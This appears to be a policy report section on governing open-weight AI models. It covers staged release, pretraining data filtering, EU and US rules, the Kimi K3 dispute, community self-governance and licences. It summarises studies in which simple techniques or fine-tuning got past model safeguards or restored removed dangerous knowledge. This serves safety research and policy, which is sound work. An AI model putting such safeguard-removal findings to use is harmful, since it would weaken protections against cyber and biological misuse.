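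A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and the delay could let programmers repair some of them before attackers got the same tool. But two weeks is a short time for such work, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards.

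Researchers dispute how much the safeguards improved. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai employees, present the release as an example of good practice. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the published model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Their employer, Anthropic, sells competing models. An agreement would therefore need a tester with no stake in the result.

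### Training that leaves dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge needed to answer usually remains in the model, so some researchers have tried to keep that knowledge out from the start.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from their training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens each. A program searched every document for specialist terms, kept those with few or no matches (about 92 percent of the total) and flagged the rest. In one version, a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version dropped every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

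O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they matched an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, so someone modifying the model would be less likely to bring it back by accident.

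The attack was small compared with the original training:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 1/1,800

It took about 17 hours on two chips. The result is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but it does not show what a group with much more computing power could do.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refines the method by removing individual words or word fragments, which keeps the useful parts of a document that contains a few unwanted passages. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about 1 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text and trained normally on the rest. Every 50 steps, they added one step that used the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical documents.

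They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then removal after training | Filtering with suppression during training | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
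| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. But even the best result, 2.09 million tokens, is only about 0.01 percent of the text used to train that model. Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest model and trained each model only once, so the trend needs confirmation.

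Filtering alone looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in large part because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, and a model may improve at that partly by picking up style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked models factual questions. A treaty that required "tamper-resistant" models would have to specify the test, since the same method could pass one and fail the other.

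*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could suit staged release. Developers give a model a removable module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and train the model so that most of its knowledge of that subject is stored in the module. They could then delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep a complete version for approved laboratories.

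In a model with 800 million weights and four such subjects, deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. The reduced model also resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data. The method continued to match filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights. Larger models lost more of the sensitive ability relative to complete models of the same size, but they were still better at it than smaller ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that nobody has tested the method at frontier scale and that the company, which collaborated on the research, does not use it in its products.

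All these methods make misuse harder without ruling it out. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with a question, and none of the defences tested in *Deep Ignorance* withstood every combination of attacks. The models in that study were also far smaller than Kimi K3.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of AI. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that fine-tuning image generators on entirely safe pictures still increased the share of unsafe output. Filtering is already the usual safeguard for open models of proteins and genomes, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the findings from language models apply to them.

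Hacking may be the hardest ability to keep out of a model by filtering its training data, because attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. A developer can, however, leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, so an agreement could reasonably require filtering for biology long before it could require anything similar for hacking.

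Filtering also has to happen before training, so a duty to filter would have to apply months before a model's release. If officials first examine the model just before release, they can approve or block it, but the developer would have to retrain it to exclude the dangerous text.

### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

A later modifier may make a model more dangerous, however careful the original developer is. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the organisation that trained it and put it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computation that went into the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional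 circumstances. A modifier who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification. The one-third threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

Take again the student in Brazil, whose fine-tuning on 100 million tokens used 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the developer had trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, that training would have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the student would become a provider only above one third of it:

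6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 50,000 times as much computation as the student used, or about 5 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the limit becomes one third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model. That is still about 800 times as much as the student used. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute limit is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

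The Commission uses the amount of computation spent on modifying a model as a sign of whether the modification has significantly changed the model's abilities, generality or risk. That is reasonable when a company spends months extending a model, but not when someone removes its refusals.

The guidelines are more useful for decentralized training. When several organisations develop a model together, the provider is typically whoever coordinates them, though it may be the group itself. Pluralis and Covenant AI coordinated their 2026 runs, so European regulators would have had someone to approach if those models had come under the Act. If a run had no coordinator, regulators would have to deal with a group that may have no legal form.

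Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider whether modifiers should have direct legal duties. The main argument for such duties is that modifiers can improve a model's capabilities or weaken its safety features, which can make the rules for base-model developers ineffective. However, regulators would struggle to supervise modifiers because they are numerous, varied and growing quickly in number, and the burden of complying could discourage useful work.

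Governments could instead require base-model developers to reduce the risks of later modification. They could also clarify when modifiers are liable for harm under existing law, or publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues expect duties on base-model developers to be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Starting with base-model developers also makes sense for an international agreement, because there are few enough of them to supervise. But developers cannot control how people modify open weights, so their duties have to concern what they publish.

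### American bills on open weights

The United States has no general rule on publishing weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) observed in September that every restriction Congress had enacted works through the government's own purchasing. The defence bill of December 2025, for example, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a system for testing high-risk frontier models before deployment, but Loke and Casper note in The Wire China that the system is voluntary.

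The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. The bill counts releasing a system outside the developer's custody as deployment, which would cover publishing weights. California's SB 53, which became law the same month, is less demanding. It requires developers above the same threshold to publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. It also counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment.

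An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set a separate threshold for people who modify models. They would have taken on a developer's duties if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model. That threshold would still have left out nearly everyone who modifies models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* instead proposes a reward: protection from antitrust law, which leading AI companies have requested from Congress so that they can cooperate on security. Only companies that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The requirement would also increase the number of American open models.

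### The dispute over Kimi K3

These questions became a public dispute after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. According to Sharma, independent tests placed the model within one generation of the American frontier. The Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". One complaint was that Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation, or training one model on another's output.

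Technology companies replied with an open letter on 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 230 companies and organisations signed, including Nvidia and Meta. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but signed over the following weekend. Open Athena and Prime Intellect, two of the smaller developers of open models, also signed.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying the prices charged for frontier models. They add that competition among developers and hosts lowers costs, and that customers keep control of their data and can change supplier. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers',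 and that outsiders can find and repair faults in a model they can inspect. In their view, relying on a few closed models is also dangerous because a single failure or break-in could affect everyone. They want the government to act against unlawful copying without restricting distillation in general, a common and legitimate technique.

Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports. Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

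Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression, whether or not it published them. He wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation. He also worried that models would be misused in cyberattacks or biological attacks, so he proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus with a model's help, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

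Both sides oppose banning open weights and value testing. They disagree about whether testing must come before release and be compulsory, and about who benefits when a dangerous capability becomes public. Under Commey's formula, the second question is partly a matter of measurement, because the answer depends on how easily attackers and defenders can find substitutes. The answer may also differ by subject. Hugging Face's use of an open model after a break-in supports the letter's position on cybersecurity but provides little evidence about viruses.

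Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome, so those interests don't show which side is right. A ban would shield Anthropic from competitors, as Amodei acknowledged, and many signatories make money by hosting open models or selling the chips that run them. Sharma thinks the debate neglects the risk that countries will come to depend on the Chinese chips, cloud services and future releases that accompany a free model.

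Moonshot did not publish the weights for eleven days after the announcement. The reported American measures could have cost Moonshot money or discouraged American companies from hosting its model, but they could not have made it run a safety test before publishing. Only the Chinese government could readily require that. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global and include China to work, and he thought this might be possible because biological attacks would threaten China too.

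### What a foreign inspector can verify

Each government would want to know that the other was enforcing the duties. Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights suit an agreement between the United States and China because either side can inspect them without relying on the other. They also see a shared interest, since a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against open models.

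Both countries already run such tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release. CAISI has also tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 at developing cyberattacks|CAISI. In China, a government-affiliated think tank has examined 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

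 These examples support the claim that rivals can inspect each other's open models without permission.

A download cannot settle every question that an agreement would raise, however:

| What the inspector wants to know | Can the published weights show it? |
|---|---|
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests? | Yes, for the published version |
| Is it the same model that the developer's own government tested? | Yes, if that government publishes a digital fingerprint of the file |
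| How much retraining would undo the safeguards? | Partly, up to the effort the inspector puts in |
| Did the developer test the model before release? | No, the inspector needs the developer's records |
| What have modifiers done to their copies? | Only if they publish them |

An inspector who finds a dangerous fault 22 days after release cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded, though the finding might lead to stricter rules for the developer's next model. To prevent the release, the inspector would need the weights beforehand, and a Chinese company might hesitate to give an unpublished model to the American government. Inspection before release would therefore require much of the trust that Loke and Casper hoped to avoid needing. Each government could instead test its own companies' models before release, then check the other's work by downloading the published models.

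The larger gap is that people can modify a model after it is published. Suppose American inspectors download the Chinese company's model and correctly report that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. The student in Brazil then fine-tunes the model on attack code. The report is still accurate about the original model, but the attack on the hospital in Chicago uses the modified one.

Inspectors can reduce this gap by retraining copies themselves to measure how much effort a dangerous modification takes, although they cannot find out what every modifier has done. The two governments could then agree on a minimum, such as requiring a published model to withstand fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly what the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted. Either side could check this on its own computers. The student's run used only 100 million tokens, but it concerned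 hacking, for which no comparable safeguard exists yet.

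## Rules that developer communities make for themselves

Duties on base-model developers apply only up to publication. Governments can supervise few of the people who modify models afterwards, but those people might still restrain one another. Open-source programmers have run large projects for decades without a government in charge, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many farmers, fishers and forest users governing themselves in a similar way.

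### Ostrom's evidence

Many people can use a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or an irrigation canal, and any of them can overuse it. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, describes groups that shared such resources for generations without ruining them. Standard theory predicted that this would be impossible unless a government or a private owner took control. Ostrom looked for the particular rules that made these groups succeed and found none that worked everywhere. Her team recorded 112 different rules for sharing out a harvest. She settled instead on eight broad "design principles" that lasting groups tended to follow and failed ones did not. In a later review of more than 100 studies of these principles, two thirds of the studies supported her.

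Her laboratory experiments suggest why such groups succeed. Eight players each divided some tokens between a safe market with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more in. A player with e tokens who put x of them into the shared resource earned:

earnings = w × (e − x) + (x ÷ X) × F(X)

Here w is the safe return per token, X is the group's total and F(X) is the resource's total yield. If the players followed their own interest, the theory predicted a total of 64 tokens, but they would have earned considerably more with a total of 36. Groups that could not communicate put in even more than 64. Once the players could talk face to face, they usually agreed on a lower total and mostly kept to it, although nobody could enforce the promise. Groups that discussed and adopted their own system of fines did best, reaching 90 percent of the maximum. Players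 who could fine one another but not talk did so so heavily that the fines wiped out the gains.

In an experiment in Colombia, villagers who used local forests played a similar game. In five villages, the players could discuss it. In five others, the researchers imposed the ideal limit and inspected each player with a probability of one in 16. Villagers under the limit took more than those who could talk. This is a good argument for letting communities make their own rules when the alternative is a law that officials can rarely enforce. Most proposals to regulate modifiers would create such a law.

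Open-source AI differs from a fishery, however. Fishers who overfish lose their own livelihood, while someone who publishes a dangerous model may never meet the people it harms. Downloading a model also does not use it up. Modifiers could all lose public tolerance of open models, but each would bear only a small part of that loss. Ostrom also found that people behaved roughly as selfishly as theory predicts when they could not communicate and did not know one another's reputations. Modifiers on a chat server can talk, but someone with a new username has no reputation to protect.

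### The principles applied

*Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) notes that researchers have used Ostrom's principles to study Wikipedia and the Drupal software project. The principles fit large open-source projects fairly well, but they fit modified AI models much less well.

| Principle | A large open-source project | Modified open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users and the resource | Yes for the official version, no for copies | No, anyone can download the files |
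| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Partly, since many companies that use the software also pay developers | No, outsiders suffer most of the harm |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | Varies, and founders often have the last word | Only within small groups |
| Users, or people answerable to them, do the monitoring | Yes, proposed changes are usually public | Only for models that people upload |
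| Punishments start low and increase | Often | A host or chat group can do this on its own site |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Usually | Only within small groups |
| The government lets users make their own rules | Yes | Mostly |
| Small groups work within larger ones | Yes, in projects as large as Linux | Rarely |

**Membership.** Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager divided ownership of a resource into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. An open-source licence gives everyone the equivalent of the first three. A project can exclude people only from its official version. That is enough to protect the quality of Linux, but it would not keep a dangerous model from the public, because unofficial copies would be just as dangerous.

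Many projects begin under the control of their founders, an arrangement that *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) calls "implicit feudalism". Some later publish a governance file beside the code, setting out who decides what. *A Human Behavioral Baseline for Collective Governance in Software Projects* (Noori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier and later versions of these files from 710 projects. Over time, projects defined more roles and actions and spread them more evenly, while the mix of rules stayed stable. The written rules may not match who really decides.

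The software used to build AI models has rules of this kind too. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026) examined three widely used toolkits, PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, and found that all three have written workflows but organise authority very differently. But Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that authority over the design and release of the models themselves stays mostly with their creators. Alibaba and the developers who fine-tune its Qwen models, for example, have no vote on each other's training.

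**Monitoring.** Linux developers post proposed changes on public mailing lists, where anyone can object, and the project's records show who wrote each line. Reviewers can often work out what a change to a program does by reading it, but nobody can do this with a change to billions of weights. A community therefore has to know that a modified model exists and then test it, and testing takes money and skill. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that volunteers can reliably sustain safety work such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and watching for new harms.

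**Graduated punishment.** The Linux kernel's *Code of Conduct* has a four-person committee that publishes reports on its work. Communities often set up such bodies late. A project that *Nip it in the Bud* (2023) calls Apex created its moderation team after what one member described as "a public relations fiasco". Moderators typically start with a warning, then impose a temporary ban, then a permanent one. A chat group of modifiers can follow the same steps, but the harshest penalty it can impose is removal from the chat.

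### Exclusion when anyone can fork

Unlike a fishing cooperative, which can keep an expelled member's boat out of the harbour, an open-source project cannot stop an expelled programmer from forking the code.

Expulsion can still make a developer's work harder. In November 2024 the Linux committee had Kent Overstreet, who maintained the bcachefs file system, suspended for one release cycle over abusive language to another developer. After more disputes, mainly over late changes, Linus Torvalds removed bcachefs from the kernel in September 2025. Overstreet still distributes it separately, but users now have to install it themselves, and he has to adapt it whenever the kernel changes. Most programmers would rather follow the rules than take on that work.

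The right to fork also protects members from their leaders. In August 2023, HashiCorp put its popular tool Terraform under a more restrictive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 140 companies moved to a fork called OpenTofu within six weeks. Maintainers who know this can happen have a reason to listen to members, which partly makes up for members' lack of a vote in many projects.

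Expulsion deters people to the extent that they need what only the community can provide, such as reviews, updates and a respected name. A kernel developer needs all of these for years. Someone who fine-tunes and uploads a single model may need nothing more from anyone, and the files would have spread before any ban.

### The McHardy case

The Linux community spent years trying to restrain one of its members, Patrick McHardy. The dispute concerned the GNU General Public License (GPL), under which anyone may distribute Linux if they also offer the source code. A company that sells a device containing Linux without offering the code infringes copyright. The lawyer Heather Meeker explains in *Patrick McHardy and copyright profiteering* (2017) that each contributor keeps the copyright in their own work, and any of them can sue a violator.

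McHardy had led the core team of Netfilter, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. Meeker estimates that he wrote well under 0.25 percent of the kernel, but that was enough to make claims in Germany. According to *Opposing the Monetization of Linux*, his method was to find a company that was breaking the licence, have it sign an agreement to pay a penalty for any later violation, then find another violation and demand the money. Some of the kernel's leading developers, quoted in Slashdot's *Friendlier GPL-Enforcement Permission Proposed By Linux Kernel Developers*, put the payments at "at least a few million Euros".

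Most of McHardy's colleagues also wanted companies to obey the GPL, but they thought lawsuits should be a last resort and never a source of personal income. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the licence, contacted McHardy in 2014, and he soon stopped replying. Kühn and Sandler (2016) write in *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work* that the charity invited him to help write a set of enforcement principles and later to endorse them, and that he answered neither invitation. In June 2016 the netfilter project (2016) published a pledge to follow the principles, and its developers signed the pledge individually. The core team suspended McHardy the same year because, according to a participant in the mailing-list discussion *GPL defense issues*, he refused to explain himself to the team.

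McHardy lost his position when he was suspended, but he kept his copyright. In July 2017 he bought a satellite receiver from Geniatech Europe, found that it broke the licence, and had a court order against the company by September.

### A promise made by separate signatures

In October 2017 the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board responded to this kind of enforcement with the Kernel Enforcement Statement, as LWN, a Linux news site, reported. Under the kernel's version of the GPL, a violator loses the licence immediately. Developers who signed the Statement promised to restore the licence permanently to first-time violators who fixed the problem within 30 days of being notified.

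Nobody could make this promise for Linux as a whole. The text in the kernel's documentation includes the words "we speak only for ourselves", followed by more than 100 names. Developers joined by adding themselves to the list. *Add Frank Rowand to list of enforcement statement endorsers* (Rowand, 2017), for example, is a one-line change. A German court later put the number of people who had edited the kernel at more than 15,000, so fewer than one in 100 are on the list. But the list includes Torvalds and many senior maintainers, who wrote far more than the average contributor.

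The promise had some legal force. Its signers worded it as an additional permission under their licence, and it also covers whoever later acquires their copyrights. Alan Cox, a veteran kernel developer, wrote that in much of the world people who promise not to enforce a right cannot then enforce it. He refused to sign because he thought the text had no exception for developers whom a company sues first. Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that it had one (Greg KH, 2017, *Documentation*).

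McHardy is not on the list, so the Statement did not limit him. Harald Welte, a former Netfilter leader, wrote in *On the Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement* (2017) that it also changed "little to nothing" in Germany. Violators there could already regain their rights by starting to comply. The Statement did make it harder for any signer to copy McHardy's method in countries with stricter law. It also gave companies a public standard for judging demands for money.

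Courts finally restrained McHardy. Welte attended a hearing in Cologne in March 2018 and described it in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing* (2018). The judges thought McHardy could make claims only about the parts he had written, and that he had not clearly shown which parts were his. He withdrew his request and had to pay the costs. Geniatech alleged that he had pursued at least 38 cases and collected more than €2 million, but the court did not examine those allegations.

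Three current and former members of the Netfilter core team, including Welte, sued McHardy in 2020. The District Court of Mannheim's *Court Order* (2022) records their settlement, dated December 2021. Under the settlement, all four may enforce their copyrights in Linux or Netfilter only if a majority of the active core team approves the request within two weeks. A company that faces an unapproved claim can use the settlement in its defence. According to *Settlement with Patrick McHardy* (Neira Ayuso, 2022), the settlement also covers penalties under McHardy's earlier agreements. The plaintiffs paid the costs of the case.

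The community thus needed about seven years and a lawsuit to bind one member whose name and country everyone knew. McHardy also depended on the courts, because his demands mattered only if a judge might enforce them. But someone who modifies a model and wants to publish it needs no court and may be anonymous.

Modifiers could adopt a statement like the kernel developers', and like the Deed of Commitment for armed groups, it would need no treaty. Each signature would remove one possible publisher, but the unilateralist's curse would still apply to everyone who had not signed. The pledge would probably also be weaker in law than the kernel developers' statement. They gave up part of a right they held against particular companies, and those companies could rely on the promise in court. If a modifier broke a pledge not to publish something, it is unclear who could sue.

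### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer can also attach conditions to the model itself. BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer and published its 176 billion weights in July 2022. BLOOM's Responsible AI License (RAIL) let anyone use and modify the model but banned a list of uses, including disinformation, medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passed on BLOOM or a modified version had to impose the same bans on the next user. The image generator Stable Diffusion and the coding model StarCoder came out under similar licences.

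Such a licence is appealing because no one has to negotiate with modifiers. They accept the terms by using the model, and the terms should accompany every copy. The Open Source Initiative does not regard these licences as open source, because its definition requires that people be allowed to use a system for any purpose.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked whether licence terms carry over from datasets to models and then to software. They collected the licence labels of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face up to April 2025, then searched GitHub for software projects that used any of 9,112 popular models. To exclude projects that merely mentioned a model, they analysed the code for commands that ran it. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

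They then compared each model's licence with that of the project using it. Of 362,424 links where both licences were known, 128,568, or 35.5 percent, broke the model's terms. In 85 percent of these violations, a project with a permissive licence, which allows almost anything, used a model with an AI-specific licence, such as a RAIL or Meta's Llama licence. Only 0.4 percent of projects using models under AI-specific licences kept that type of licence.

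Those figures depend on the definition of a violation. A licence-checking system from the European Union found problems in only 3.2 percent of the same links, because it was not designed for AI licences. Jewitt and colleagues counted a project as violating an AI licence if it failed to pass on the terms. They examined licence labels rather than what the software did, so a harmless translation app may count as a violation while a surveillance program with the correct label does not. Choosing a different licence would have fixed 86 percent of the violations, so many of them look like carelessness.

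*Don't Trust the Label*, by the same team, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licences were kept from model to application in 4.2 percent of cases, slightly more often than in the team's other sample. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's label. These figures cover popular models whose developers had declared their training data, which developers do for only about 7 percent of models on Hugging Face.

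Large companies are careless with licences too. Permissive licences usually require little more than including the licence text and a copyright notice. The team's *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 datasets and models from major organisations on Hugging Face, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and found that only seven had both. An agreement that relied on licence labels would therefore fail even if nobody set out to break it.

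There is no well-known court case in which a developer enforced the use restrictions in a RAIL. The GPL has a long record in court, partly because anyone can buy a device and check whether the source code came with it. To enforce a ban on using a model for surveillance, a developer would have to find out what someone does on a private computer, and then have the money and the will to sue. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need compliance to add contracts or restrict access, which means giving up some openness.

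A licence that restricts use probably works best on companies whose lawyers read it before approving a model. It can also give a hosting platform clear grounds to remove a modified version. It would have little effect on someone who modifies a model, has no lawyers and shares the files directly.

### The amateur biologists' codes of 2011

Amateur biologists faced a similar problem earlier. By 2011, they were setting up shared laboratories in several countries, and journalists and officials worried that an amateur might make something dangerous. DIYbio.org, a network founded in 2008, brought local groups together to write codes of ethics. European groups drafted theirs in London in May 2011, and North American groups met in San Francisco that July.

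Both codes are short lists of principles that call for safety, openness, education and using biotechnology only for peaceful purposes. The European code adds that members should be accountable for their actions. The drafters came from local groups and had no authority over other amateurs. People joined by following the code or by belonging to a laboratory that had adopted it. Neither code set up a membership register, inspections or penalties.

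Nobody seems to have measured the codes' effect. In 2013 the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, surveyed 305 amateur biologists and found that 8 percent worked only at home. Most therefore worked at least partly where others could see them, but they might have done so even without the codes, because laboratory equipment is expensive. No amateur biologist is known to have caused a serious outbreak, but this is weak evidence that the codes work, because such an outbreak would have been unlikely anyway.

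People who disagreed with the codes could ignore them. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, who sold gene-editing kits to the public, injected himself with gene-editing material at a conference in San Francisco. Many amateur biologists criticised him, but they could not stop him or his company. California later passed a law requiring sellers of gene-therapy kits to warn customers not to use the kits on themselves.

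A shared laboratory owns its equipment, so it can see what members are doing and lock out anyone who breaks the rules. AI communities mostly lack this advantage. The closest equivalent in AI is a decentralized training run like the one Pluralis organised, which could refuse to admit a contributor's computer. But someone who fine-tunes a model on a rented chip needs no permission from other people who modify models.

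### Norms among open AI groups

The open AI groups' clearest agreements concern shared tools and data. Most model files used to come in a format that could run hidden malicious code when opened. Hugging Face created a safer format, safetensors. In 2023 it paid for an independent security review of the format together with Stability AI and EleutherAI, a research group that began on a chat server. Developers now use safetensors widely, although no law requires it. The norm needs little outside enforcement, because anyone who releases a modified model in the older format will lose users who do not trust those files.

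EleutherAI and its partners contributed to another shared standard in June 2025 by publishing the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed training text. Developers who want to avoid copyright disputes have a reason to use it. EleutherAI researchers also helped produce *Deep Ignorance* and published its filtered models for others to study. Other groups can follow these examples but are not required to.

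LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets for image models, showed that a community can also correct a serious mistake. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that one of its datasets contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. People who had already downloaded the old version could keep using it.

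No comparable norm on dangerous capabilities seems to have emerged among modifiers in 2025 or 2026. They have no widely accepted list of capabilities not to publish, and no common rule against removing a model's refusals. Smith and colleagues held a workshop on responsible openness, where participants from companies, universities, governments and non-profits disagreed about whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to other goals, and whether it should be mandatory or depend on circumstances. Modifiers would probably disagree at least as much, and some publish models without refusals because they oppose such restrictions on principle.

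A norm against publishing models that never refuse would lack the advantage that made safetensors succeed. Many users look specifically for these models, so a modifier who ignored the norm would gain users, and would gain more as other modifiers followed it.

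## Agreements designed to work without everyone

People who modify open models share no rule against publishing dangerous ones, and limiting the organisations that train base models would probably only delay the spread of a capability. The delay is still useful if people use it to repair whatever the capability threatens. An agreement to make these repairs does not need open developers to sign, as long as the repairs are finished before they publish.

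### The adaptation buffer

New AI capabilities usually appear first in a few closed models and then spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before they spread an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She shares the worry but expects such controls to fail in the long run. The cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, so a government can follow the frontier by watching a few huge data centres. But any given ability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus, keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, so a ban on models with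 that ability would have to cover more people every year.

She compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that real nuclear controls have been enormously expensive and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

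Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They wanted societies to also reduce the harm a capability does after it spreads.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, as they already do when they keep their newest models closed. They can also forecast it sooner, for example by testing whether their models help novices make biological weapons. Developers who sign an agreement can do the forecasting without help from those who don't.

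### How far open models lag behind

The estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity comes from two kinds of test described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years' practice. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months.

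In the second kind of test, a model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One network had about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that the 32-step attack on it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

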